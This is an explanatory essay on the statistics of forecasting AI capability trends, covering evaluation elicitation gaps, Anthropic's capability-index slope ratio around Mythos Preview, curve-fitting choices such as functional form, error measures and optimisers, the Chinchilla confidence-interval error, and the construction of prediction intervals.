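A chart can include a model but omit its best score if evaluators tested it with poor tools or too few attempts. Anthropic's April system card shows how this can change a trend. In one task, models try to make a piece of code run as fast as possible, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human work. With standard tools, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a 252-fold speed-up, Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. On those figures, Mythos Preview was the first of the three to pass the 40-hour mark. But Opus 4.6 had already passed it with an experimental set of tools, reaching 427-fold, which is also higher than Mythos Preview's score.

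Stein-Perlman collected further examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Taken at face value, the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

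Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how large the typical error is. Meta's model also turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, even though the tests Meta relied on were badly wrong. But a model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the 65% figure is often more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying.

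Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. They predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of a set of software problems with simple tools and 87% with the best publicly known tools. For a set of hacking challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. They think this gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into getting good results on the hacking challenges. If so, the 66% forecast was also based on weak elicitation, and the small gap is not good evidence that better tools matter less for hacking.

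If every model gets the same weak tools, the whole curve is too low and the forecast date is too late. If only the newest models get good tools, part of the slope comes from the tools, and the forecast date may be too early. The high-elicitation forecast by Pimpale and colleagues has a version of this problem, because the tools differed from one data point to the next. A chart therefore needs to state the set-up for each point.

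### A developer's trend line in 2026

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is AI dramatically speeding up AI research. To help judge whether this has begun, Anthropic uses a trend line that it introduced in the April system card. The line shows how scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index change with model release date. About 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks set the index's scale. To look for acceleration, Anthropic picks a date, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

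Anthropic says its fit uses only the highest-scoring configuration of each model and ignores models that do not advance the frontier, which leaves few points. It also says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can reproduce the method with public scores but cannot check Anthropic's own fitted line.

The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of the three preceding models is treated as the breakpoint. The wide range is unsurprising, since Mythos Preview was the newest point and unusually high. Anthropic warned that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. It also concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, mainly because the staff involved attributed the gains to human research.

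The next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both landed on the old, slower trend, but they did not affect the ratio because it counts only models that set a record. Leaving them out makes sense for tracking the best available model. But they are relevant evidence about whether the company's research has sped up, and excluding them makes the acceleration look stronger.

In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 points, nominally the highest score so far, but treated it as a non-frontier model because its lead over Mythos 5, at 161.3, was well within the margin of error. In September, Anthropic referred to Opus 5 as its previous frontier. By then it had recalculated the index with more benchmarks, which put Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5. These changes were small compared with the error bars, but larger than the original gap between the models. When the newest scores are this close,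 a rule that admits only record-setting models therefore still requires judgment.

By September, Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, after which progress returned to roughly its earlier pace. Anyone who had extended the steep trend from April would have forecast too much progress.

Unreleased models could cause the opposite error. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that the company routinely trains and tests exploratory models it does not intend to release. Model 2 was one of these, and staff were using it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic's September system card mentions Model 2, but not in its discussion of the trend. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5, or about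 a month of progress. He suspects this understates its lead, because Anthropic built it for internal work and may not have given it the broad range of skills the index measures.

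## Choosing the curve to fit

After choosing which scores to plot, a forecaster must fit a curve to them, which takes four more decisions. The functional form is the family of curves to search, such as straight lines or power laws. The error measure turns the gaps between a curve and the data points into a single number. The optimiser is a program that adjusts the curve's parameters to make that number as small as it can, and the starting values are the parameters it begins with. Changing any of the four can move a forecast, sometimes by years, even when the resulting curves look almost the same over the range of the data.

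### Functional form

Suppose a developer measures the error of four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, and fits two curves to the results, where C is compute. The first curve, 0.5 + 2.5 × C^(−0.2), has a floor of 0.5, and the second, 2.94 × C^(−0.142), has none.

| Compute (smallest model = 1) | Curve with a floor | Curve without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
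| 10 | 2.08 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 300,000 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Over the four measured models, the curves with and without a floor are within 3% of each other, so a little noise would hide the difference. At 300 times the largest measured compute, they are far apart. The curve without a floor reaches an error of 0.70 with about a twelfth of the compute that the other curve requires. If training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, it reaches that error 17 to 22 months earlier. If models become dangerous at an error of 0.45, the curve with a floor implies that they will never reach that threshold.

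Li and colleagues tested a subtler change of form. They fitted the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, to their three collections of runs, first letting the exponents a and b differ and then forcing them to be equal. This matters because the exponents determine how a developer should divide future compute between a larger model and more text. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and under that constraint the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss changes with compute as

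D/N ∝ C^((a − b)/(a + b))

If the exponents for parameters and data are equal, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. With the refitted values of 0.3478 for parameters and 0.3658 for data, the ratio falls by about 16% for every thousandfold increase in compute. It would fall by 63% if the exponents were 0.30 and 0.40.

When Li and colleagues forced the exponents to be equal, all three collections gave a law close to the one Hoffmann and colleagues had published. When they let the exponents differ, only one collection did. They also tried the older formula Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, and it consistently implied that training on a single data point was best, whatever else they changed about the fit. They suspect this is partly because Kaplan and colleagues published so few details of their procedure.

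### Error measure

The error measure determines how strongly an unusual point affects the fitted curve. A gap of four units counts 16 times as much as a gap of one with squared errors, but four times as much with absolute errors. The Huber loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues used, is a compromise that squares small gaps and counts larger ones in proportion to their size.

In the earlier example of five models, whose last score was unusually high, least squares gave a slope of 1.41 doublings per model and put the threshold 16 months after the fifth model. Minimising the absolute gaps instead puts the threshold 25 to 27 months after the fifth model. This result is a range because every line through the first point with a slope between 1.07 and 1.10 fits equally well. The absolute measure is largely unaffected by the fifth score, which protects the forecast if that score was a mistake but delays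 the warning if it was the first sign of faster progress.

Many researchers take logarithms first, because this turns a simple power law into a straight line that is easy to fit. It also gives more weight to errors in small values. If a model's true failure rate is 2% and a test measures 1%, the gap on a logarithmic scale is about 34 times as large as the gap between 50% and 49%. Li and colleagues generally advise against the shortcut for this reason. *Ambiguous Fits*, by Mlodozeniec and Frei, reports informally that comparing logarithms gave better extrapolations of loss than comparing raw values. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can compare logarithms without forcing the curve to be a straight line.

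Li and colleagues compared four error measures in their own refits: squared, absolute, Huber, and Huber applied to logarithms. Changing the measure affected the resulting laws less than changing most other parts of the procedure. But the recommended amounts of training text still varied widely, and the effect of each measure differed between collections.

### Optimiser and starting values

Fitting a power law with a floor requires an optimiser, because no formula gives the best fit directly, as one does for a straight line. The optimiser starts from a guess and improves it in small steps until no small step helps. It may stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a quite different curve would fit better. The usual remedy is to run the optimiser from many starting points and keep the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points.

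Li and colleagues compared five ways of starting the search:

- They optimised from every point on the 4,500-point grid.
- They optimised from only the 1,000 grid points with the lowest initial error.
- They optimised from only the single best grid point.
- They optimised from 100 randomly chosen points.
- They started from the parameter values that Hoffmann and colleagues had published.

On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, starting from the published values gave almost exactly the published law, although the full grid found a curve with a lower error. A researcher who replicates a result by starting from its answer may therefore confirm it too easily. On the second collection, every method except the single best starting point gave much the same law. On Li and colleagues' own models, the single best starting point gave the closest match to the published law, and the full grid often gave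 the law furthest from it, even though a more thorough search should give a better fit.

Changing the optimiser usually mattered less. Li and colleagues tried several standard programs, different rules for when to stop, and a plain search over a much finer grid. Many of these converged on similar curves, and the exceptions followed no obvious pattern. Stopping too early can still distort results, as it did with the error bars of the original Chinchilla fit. Readers often cannot check for such problems, because only 28 of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed described how they fitted their curves.

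### Curves that fit almost equally well

Finding the best possible curve would not settle the forecast either. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that many other curves can fit almost as well and still give very different predictions. They call this the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for the same problem in other kinds of model.

A curve is near-optimal if its total error is within a small margin, such as 1%, of the lowest error any curve in the family can achieve. A prediction envelope spans the range from the lowest to the highest prediction of all the near-optimal curves at each scale. The envelope is narrow over the data, where every near-optimal curve passes close to the points, and usually widens beyond them.

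Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that is guaranteed not to miss any of these curves. They rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter can only raise the predicted loss at the data points. The search then divides the possible parameter values into boxes. At each data point, every curve in a box predicts a loss between those predicted by the box's lowest and highest corners. If the observed loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the range. Combining these distances across the data points gives a lower bound on the error of every curve in the box. If that bound is too large, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half.

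They first demonstrated the problem by generating ten artificial data points, covering training compute from 10^17 to 10^21 operations with about 2% random noise, and fitting a power law with a floor. Depending on where it started, the optimiser found one of two curves, whose errors differed by less than 0.12% and were both within 1% of the lowest possible error. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

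Mlodozeniec and Frei designed these data to be ambiguous, so the factor of 74.6 is not typical. They drew the points from a power law whose slope changes near the low end of the data, a shape that an ordinary power law can match only by adding a floor. At 300 times the largest compute, their envelope of predicted losses runs from 0.12 to 0.24. The formula that generated the data gives about 0.045 there, far below the envelope, so every near-optimal fit underestimated progress. A prediction envelope covers only the curves in one family, and if the true curve belongs to another, all the near-optimal fits can be wrong in the same direction.

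For real data, Mlodozeniec and Frei used four sets of training runs: 123 from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 that used the public text collection DCLM, and 81 from Delphi, an open suite of models. They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula with the standard procedure, using 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other curves that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute that these extreme curves predicted for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 on one dataset and by as much as 146 on another. If compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, a factor of 14 equals 18 to 23 months of growth, and a factor of 146 equals 33 to 43 months.

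Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had between 2% and 180% more error than the best possible fit, so a curve could sometimes be at least as good as the standard fit and still be far from the best. Denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the envelope, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points found a better curve than 3,125 did. Mlodozeniec and Frei lacked the computing power to map the envelope of a five-parameter formula at a tight margin, so nobody knows how much of the spread would remain with perfect optimisation. On the other hand, they found the extreme curves with an ordinary local search, which may have missed more extreme ones.

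### Task performance and structural breaks

These experiments all concern loss, which is unusually regular. For scores on particular tasks, a forecaster may not know which family of curves to use. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had reported that task scores are linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. The re-examination found a close fit on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, improved very noisily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

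Some of the 61% of tasks may still be predictable, since a task on which performance jumps may follow an S-curve that a straight line cannot capture. The 46 tasks also came from a single study, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Still, their finding shows that a forecaster cannot assume the functional form that worked for one task will work for another.

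The form of the curve may differ between laboratories even when they use the same task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three of them scaled differently. On a test of common sense, scores changed direction with scale in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as model design, question format and the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster who saw only that study might conclude that scale did not help.

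The hardest case for extrapolation is a structural break, a point beyond which the old curve no longer applies. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows for breaks. Reduced to one measure of scale, one break and no floor, it is

y = b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x^h/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

Here y is the error and x is the scale. On logarithmic axes, the slope is −c well before the break and −(c + h) well after it. The parameter d sets where the break comes, and f sets how gradual it is. Well before the break, the large bracket is almost exactly 1, so h, d and f have almost no effect on the data.

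Suppose h is 0.4, f is 0.1 and the break comes at a scale of 10,000. At a scale of 1,000, the break lowers the error by 0.001%, which no test could detect. At a scale of 1,000,000, the error is 16% of what the old trend predicts. A team whose largest model is at 1,000 would get the same data whether the break came at 10,000, at 20,000 or never. More computing power for the fit or a better error measure would not help, because the data contain no usable information about the break.

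A gradual break leaves traces in the data. With f equal to 1, the same break would lower the error at a scale of 1,000 by 28%, and a researcher might notice the trend bending. But a gentle bend can look like noise or a slightly different slope, so a researcher who notices it may still be unable to predict where the trend leads.

Caballero and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to some points and predicting others they had held out. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than from rival formulas. The formula is flexible, but each break adds three parameters in the one-dimensional case, and the forecaster has to estimate them from the same data, so a chart with eight frontier models cannot support many breaks. The choice of curve is also unsettled for METR's time horizons, where there are few points and the trend may have changed.

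### Forecasts that held up

Some scaling laws have nevertheless made good predictions far beyond the data they were fitted to. The Marin Project, which built Delphi, fitted its law to 81 runs and held back seven larger ones. The largest used about 275 times as much compute as any run in the fit. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, Marin used the held-out runs to verify its extrapolations. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability also succeeded across a thousandfold gap in compute, at least on problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

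Delphi is also one of the four datasets on which near-equal fits differed by a factor of 14 or more. Both results can be true because the 81 smaller runs were consistent with many curves, and Marin's happened to be one that worked, perhaps because the team fitted it well. Only the larger runs could show that it worked. Marin also trained all its models with one design and one mixture of text, an advantage safety forecasters usually lack. A chart of frontier models by release date combines many designs and training methods, so the conditions behind the curve keep changing.

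Some conclusions are also less sensitive to the fit than others. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite work that found the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter stays fairly stable despite disputes over the formula's exact values. A recommendation for models close in size to those in the data is easier to get right than a prediction of when a much larger model will cross a threshold.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

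Anthropic had to choose between curves of this kind in April 2026, when its capability index suggested that progress had sped up with Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one depended heavily on which model was the breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, transcribes the slopes from the legend of Anthropic's chart.

| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio |
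|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Almost all the variation comes from the slope after the breakpoint, which is estimated from very few models. When Opus 4.6 is the breakpoint, the only later model on the frontier is Mythos Preview, which came out two months afterwards. An error of one point in its score would therefore change the later slope by about six points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. Anthropic described the error bars on that score as quite large, because few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure such a capable model precisely.

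Even the size of the jump depends on how one reads the chart. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from a ratio of 4.28, which implies more than eight months of progress in two months. The essay also estimates the two scores by eye from Anthropic's chart and finds a rise of about 8 points, which had previously taken roughly six months.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of breakpoint. A hypothetical threshold 15 points above Mythos Preview would be about a year away on the old trend, about six months with either of the two earlier breakpoints, and less than three months with the latest one.

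Anthropic used the ratio to help judge whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, not to forecast a date. Of the three ratios, one is below 2, one is at 2 and one is far above 2. If Anthropic had relied on the ratio alone, the choice of breakpoint would have determined the result.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused a doubling. The most direct was its staff's account that the gains came from human research. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details were sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information.

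It also pointed out that the slope leading up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models. This is correct, but it limits the measure's value as a warning, because if a model begins to speed up research, the index will show the speedup only after that model's successors appear.

The third reason concerned productivity. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would not be enough to double overall progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. METR later said it suspected the staff's estimates were too high, which would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion.

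Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than they first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that its sample was not representative because it had looked only at positive claims. It based its overall decision mainly on a separate judgment that the model was not close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers.

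These arguments concern the cause of the bend. To check whether the bend was real, Anthropic recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and describes it as relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then. The refits are useful because noise can easily make the newest model on a chart look like a turning point. If earlier models had also looked like turning points when they were the newest, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean less.

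The next models were a better test. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic fitted one line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, within the normal scatter, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. The line rose 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

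That baseline of 13.6 points a year was lower than the 15.7 in the April table, even though both lines ended at Opus 4.6. Dividing the later slope of 67.4 by 13.6 would raise the ratio from 4.28 to almost 5. Anthropic regularly updates the data behind its index, so even the earlier part of the trend can change.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the result for Opus 4.7 as support for the view that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. If so, a step (one jump, then progress at the old rate) may describe the data better than a bend. In April both curves fitted equally well, because Mythos Preview was the only point above the old trend.

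By September, results from later models had made the step look more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer reports a slope ratio. It compares newer models with a single line fitted to the frontier before Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, about as far above the line as other recent models of its class. If progress had continued at the 28.8 points a year in the April table, that margin would have roughly doubled in the five months after Mythos Preview.

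## Error bars, and how uncertainty grows beyond the data

To judge whether a new model was on its trend line, Anthropic needed to estimate how widely models normally scatter around the line. Any forecast needs such an estimate. The error has several sources: the choice of test tasks, luck in each attempt, luck in training, mistakes in the measure of scale, imprecision in the fitted curve, differences between models, and the choice of curve. An error bar on a chart may cover only one or two of these.

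### Which tasks are in the test

A test contains only a sample of the tasks that matter, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. A model that passes 20 of 40 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points, so its pass rate is 50%, plus or minus about 15 points. If the capability threshold is 60%, the model's true pass rate could be on either side of it. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

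Whether this margin is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The usual formula is valid for the larger population but gives too wide an interval for the fixed benchmark. When NIST compared 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the larger population. Safety forecasts nearly always concern the larger population, because an attacker will not choose targets from the benchmark.

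The formula also fails on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, but 40 results may be too few. The table compares the formula with the Wilson interval, which includes every true pass rate that would make the observed score unsurprising.

| Tasks passed out of 40 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
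| 20 | 34.5% to 65.5% | 35.2% to 64.8% |
| 1 | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

The bottom row matters most for safety. When a model fails all 40 hacking tasks, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if it were certain that the model could never succeed. Its true pass rate could be almost 9%. The bootstrap also gives zero width, because resampling 40 failures always gives 40 failures.

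In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known pass rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely and updates on the results. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a close relative of the Bayesian one, scored best on simulated pass/fail tests, which supports this recommendation.

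Related tasks widen the margin of error. If a hacking test has eight computer networks with five tasks on each, a model that passes one task will probably pass others on the same network. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks on the same network, the 40 tasks give as much information as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent ones. The margin around a 50% score then grows from 15 points to about 27.

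Evaluators can allow for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results in the same cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on popular tests the clustered error could be more than three times the ordinary one. It recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error beside each score. But Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula is also unreliable when there is little data. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster of tasks has its own pass rate.

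### Repeated attempts

An AI agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. This removes luck within tasks but not luck in which tasks they chose. If between-task variance is B, average within-task variance is W, and a model attempts each of n tasks k times, then

SE = √(B/n + W/(nk))

Suppose a model's chances of success on 40 tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One attempt at each task gives a margin of error of about 15 points. Five attempts at each reduce it to 11, and further attempts can't bring it below 9. An evaluator who treated the five attempts at each task as 200 independent results would report a margin of only 7 points.

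*EpiBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data analysis, avoids this mistake. Each agent attempts each task three times. The researchers average the three results for each task, then calculate an interval from those averages.

Whether to add more attempts at each task or more tasks depends on where the variation in scores comes from. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the set about reading tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the set about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question. More attempts at each question would therefore help more on the fallacy set, and more questions would help more on the table set.

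Small improvements take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference between agents, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about nine complete runs of the test per agent. A one-point difference requires 36, while a ten-point difference may be visible from a single run of each agent.

### Training seeds and the measure of scale

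Models trained with different random seeds can differ in ability, as the addition experiments showed, and using more test questions doesn't measure how much they differ. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) measured both kinds of error for models that predict where a person is looking. In one comparison of two methods, resampling the test images gave a margin of about 0.10 degrees, while the variation between training seeds gave 0.58. In another, a difference between the methods seemed real with three seeds and a large set of images, but it disappeared when the researchers trained with two more seeds.

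Frontier developers can rarely afford to train a large model twice, so they should at least state that their error bars exclude variation between training runs. *M3* (2026), which fits a scaling law to models of financial markets, does this. It uses 20 training runs, one for each combination of five model sizes and four amounts of data. The paper gives one exponent as 0.379, with a 95% interval of 0.259 to 0.510, which means that a tenfold increase in scale would leave between 31% and 55% of the part of the loss that the exponent describes. It adds that the interval assumes the chosen formula and does not include variation between runs. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar warning about the intervals on its prediction errors. It resampled the held-out results 10,000 times but kept the fitted laws fixed, so the intervals include neither error in the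 fit nor variation between training runs.

Errors on the horizontal axis are harder to notice. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a developer used, and random errors in those guesses make the fitted line too flat. If the models' true positions have variance V and the errors have variance W, the slope shrinks on average to V/(V + W) of its true value. For eight models spaced one step apart, V is 5.25. If the guesses are typically off by one step, W is 1 and the slope comes out 16% too low. A threshold 16 months away would then seem to be about 19 months away. Collecting more models with equally poor estimates would narrow the interval without correcting the slope.

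### The Chinchilla interval

The next source of error is the fit. For example, the Chinchilla paper reported an interval for its scaling law that was about 50 times too narrow.

In the Chinchilla formula, the exponents a (for model size) and b (for data) determine how the best model size, N, grows with compute, C:

best N ∝ C^g, where g = b/(a + b)

If g is 0.5, model size and training text should grow by the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated g in three ways. For the estimate from fitting this formula, they reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. That interval excluded their estimates from the other two methods, which were both close to 0.5.

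In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published a table of their results, so the replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 runs from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point. A bootstrap with 4,000 refits gave 0.513 for g, with a standard error of 0.018. The corresponding 80% interval is about 0.49 to 0.54, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one.

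A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making an interval 50 times narrower takes 2,500 (50²) times as many runs. Starting from 240 runs, that would require 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

One of the lead authors later explained the cause. The team had measured how badly a curve fitted by averaging the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The same curve minimises both the average and the sum, but dividing by several hundred made each improvement so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. The same thing happened in every bootstrap refit. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so the refits agreed closely, and the team mistook this agreement for precision.

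The error affected the recommendation as well as its error bar. The faulty fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the corrected fit and in the Chinchilla model itself. With the same compute, a developer who followed the faulty fit would have trained a model a little over half the size that the corrected fit recommends. The paper also rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the part of the predicted loss that depends on data by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

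Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, refitted the formula to more precise data. This removed a possible objection to the replication, which had taken its losses from a chart whose colour scale fixed each one only to within about 0.01. The original paper stored its charts as vector graphics, which record each point's position as numbers. Sun and Xiao wrote a program that reads those numbers and converts them to data values using the axis marks. They recovered 115 runs from another chart in the paper, which showed loss on the vertical axis. Their interval for g was centred on about 0.50 and was about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the published width.

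Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the original solution instead of searching from scratch. Researchers often take this shortcut to save time. A bootstrap measures uncertainty only if each refit can reach a different solution, so researchers should report how they started the refits and whether the refits converged.

The main conclusion of Hoffmann and colleagues, that model size and training text should grow together, still held after the correction. But nobody published the correction for two years, and confirming it from the original data points took another two. If the paper had included a table of its 400 or so results, any reader could have checked the interval in an afternoon.

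Even a correct optimiser can't make up for a poor choice of runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains that if all the runs have similar ratios of text to model size, several fitted parameters can change together with almost no effect on the fit. The intervals for those parameters are then very wide, and optimisers that start from different values can stop at very different ones.

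### From the trend line to the next model

A confidence interval for a fitted line shows where the average trend probably is. The next model's score will not fall exactly on that trend, so forecasting it requires a prediction interval, which is wider. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against refitting a curve to resampled data and presenting the spread of the refitted curves as the uncertainty of a prediction, because this leaves out the scatter of new results around the curve.

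For a straight line, the prediction interval follows from adding up three variances. Suppose there are n models at positions x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄, and that their scores scatter around the true line with standard deviation σ. The spread of the positions is

Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The fitted line always passes through the average of the data, and its height there has variance σ²/n. Its slope has variance σ²/Sxx. At a distance of x − x̄ from the middle, an error in the slope is multiplied by that distance, which contributes (x − x̄)² × σ²/Sxx. Finally, the new model has its own scatter, σ². These errors are independent of one another, so the variances add:

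variance of the prediction error = σ² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Nobody knows σ, so the forecaster uses s, the scatter estimated from the data, and allows for the error in s with a multiplier from the t distribution. The prediction interval is therefore the value on the fitted line plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

The 1 under the square root represents the new model's own scatter around the line, which more data cannot remove. Without the 1, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line.

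Suppose a developer has released eight models, one every four months, at x = 0 to 7. The fitted line rises by one doubling per model, and the scores typically differ from it by half a doubling, so s is 0.5. The mean position is 3.5, Sxx is 42, and for eight points and 95% coverage t is 2.447. The margins, in doublings, are

| Months after the last model | Margin for the trend line | Margin for a new model |
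|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.8 | ±1.5 |
| 8 | ±1.1 | ±1.7 |
| 16 | ±1.5 | ±1.9 |
| 32 | ±2.2 | ±2.5 |

If the capability threshold is four doublings above the last fitted value, the line reaches it after 16 months. The upper edge of the 95% prediction band reaches it after about 9 months and the lower edge after about 25. So a model released 9 months from now has about a 2.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and one released 25 months from now has about a 97.5% chance. A developer who wants safeguards ready before the risk is appreciable has to plan for 9 months rather than 16.

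A chart that gave an interval only for the doubling time would convey much less uncertainty, because it would leave out the error in today's level and the scatter of the next model. In this example that interval is 3.4 to 4.9 months, so the four doublings would put the crossing between 13 and 20 months away.

The band covers some of the sources of error described earlier. Luck in testing or training that affects each model separately increases the scatter around the line, and therefore s. Errors that all the models share do not increase the scatter, so the band leaves them out. If every model took the same 40 tasks, and those tasks are easier than real attacks, every score is too high, but the points can still lie close to a line.

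The calculation also assumes that a straight line is the right fit and will remain so. If the doubling time halved immediately after the last model, the trend would cross the threshold in 8 months, which is before the early edge of the band.

Forecasters can relax some of these assumptions by using past errors directly. *Practical Scaling Laws* recommends conformal prediction, in which researchers sort the runs by scale, predict larger runs from smaller ones, and record how wrong each prediction was. They then use the range of those errors as the margin for the next prediction. The method still assumes that the next error will resemble the earlier ones, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 recorded errors. That is feasible with hundreds of small training runs, but not with a chart of eight frontier models.

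### Small errors far from the data

A straight line is easier to extrapolate than a power law with a floor. Zhao and Ren point out that such a power law also requires the forecaster to estimate the floor, and that errors in the floor, the slope and the height of the curve are linked. They illustrate the widening uncertainty band with artificial data in which the floor is known, so a real forecast would be less certain.

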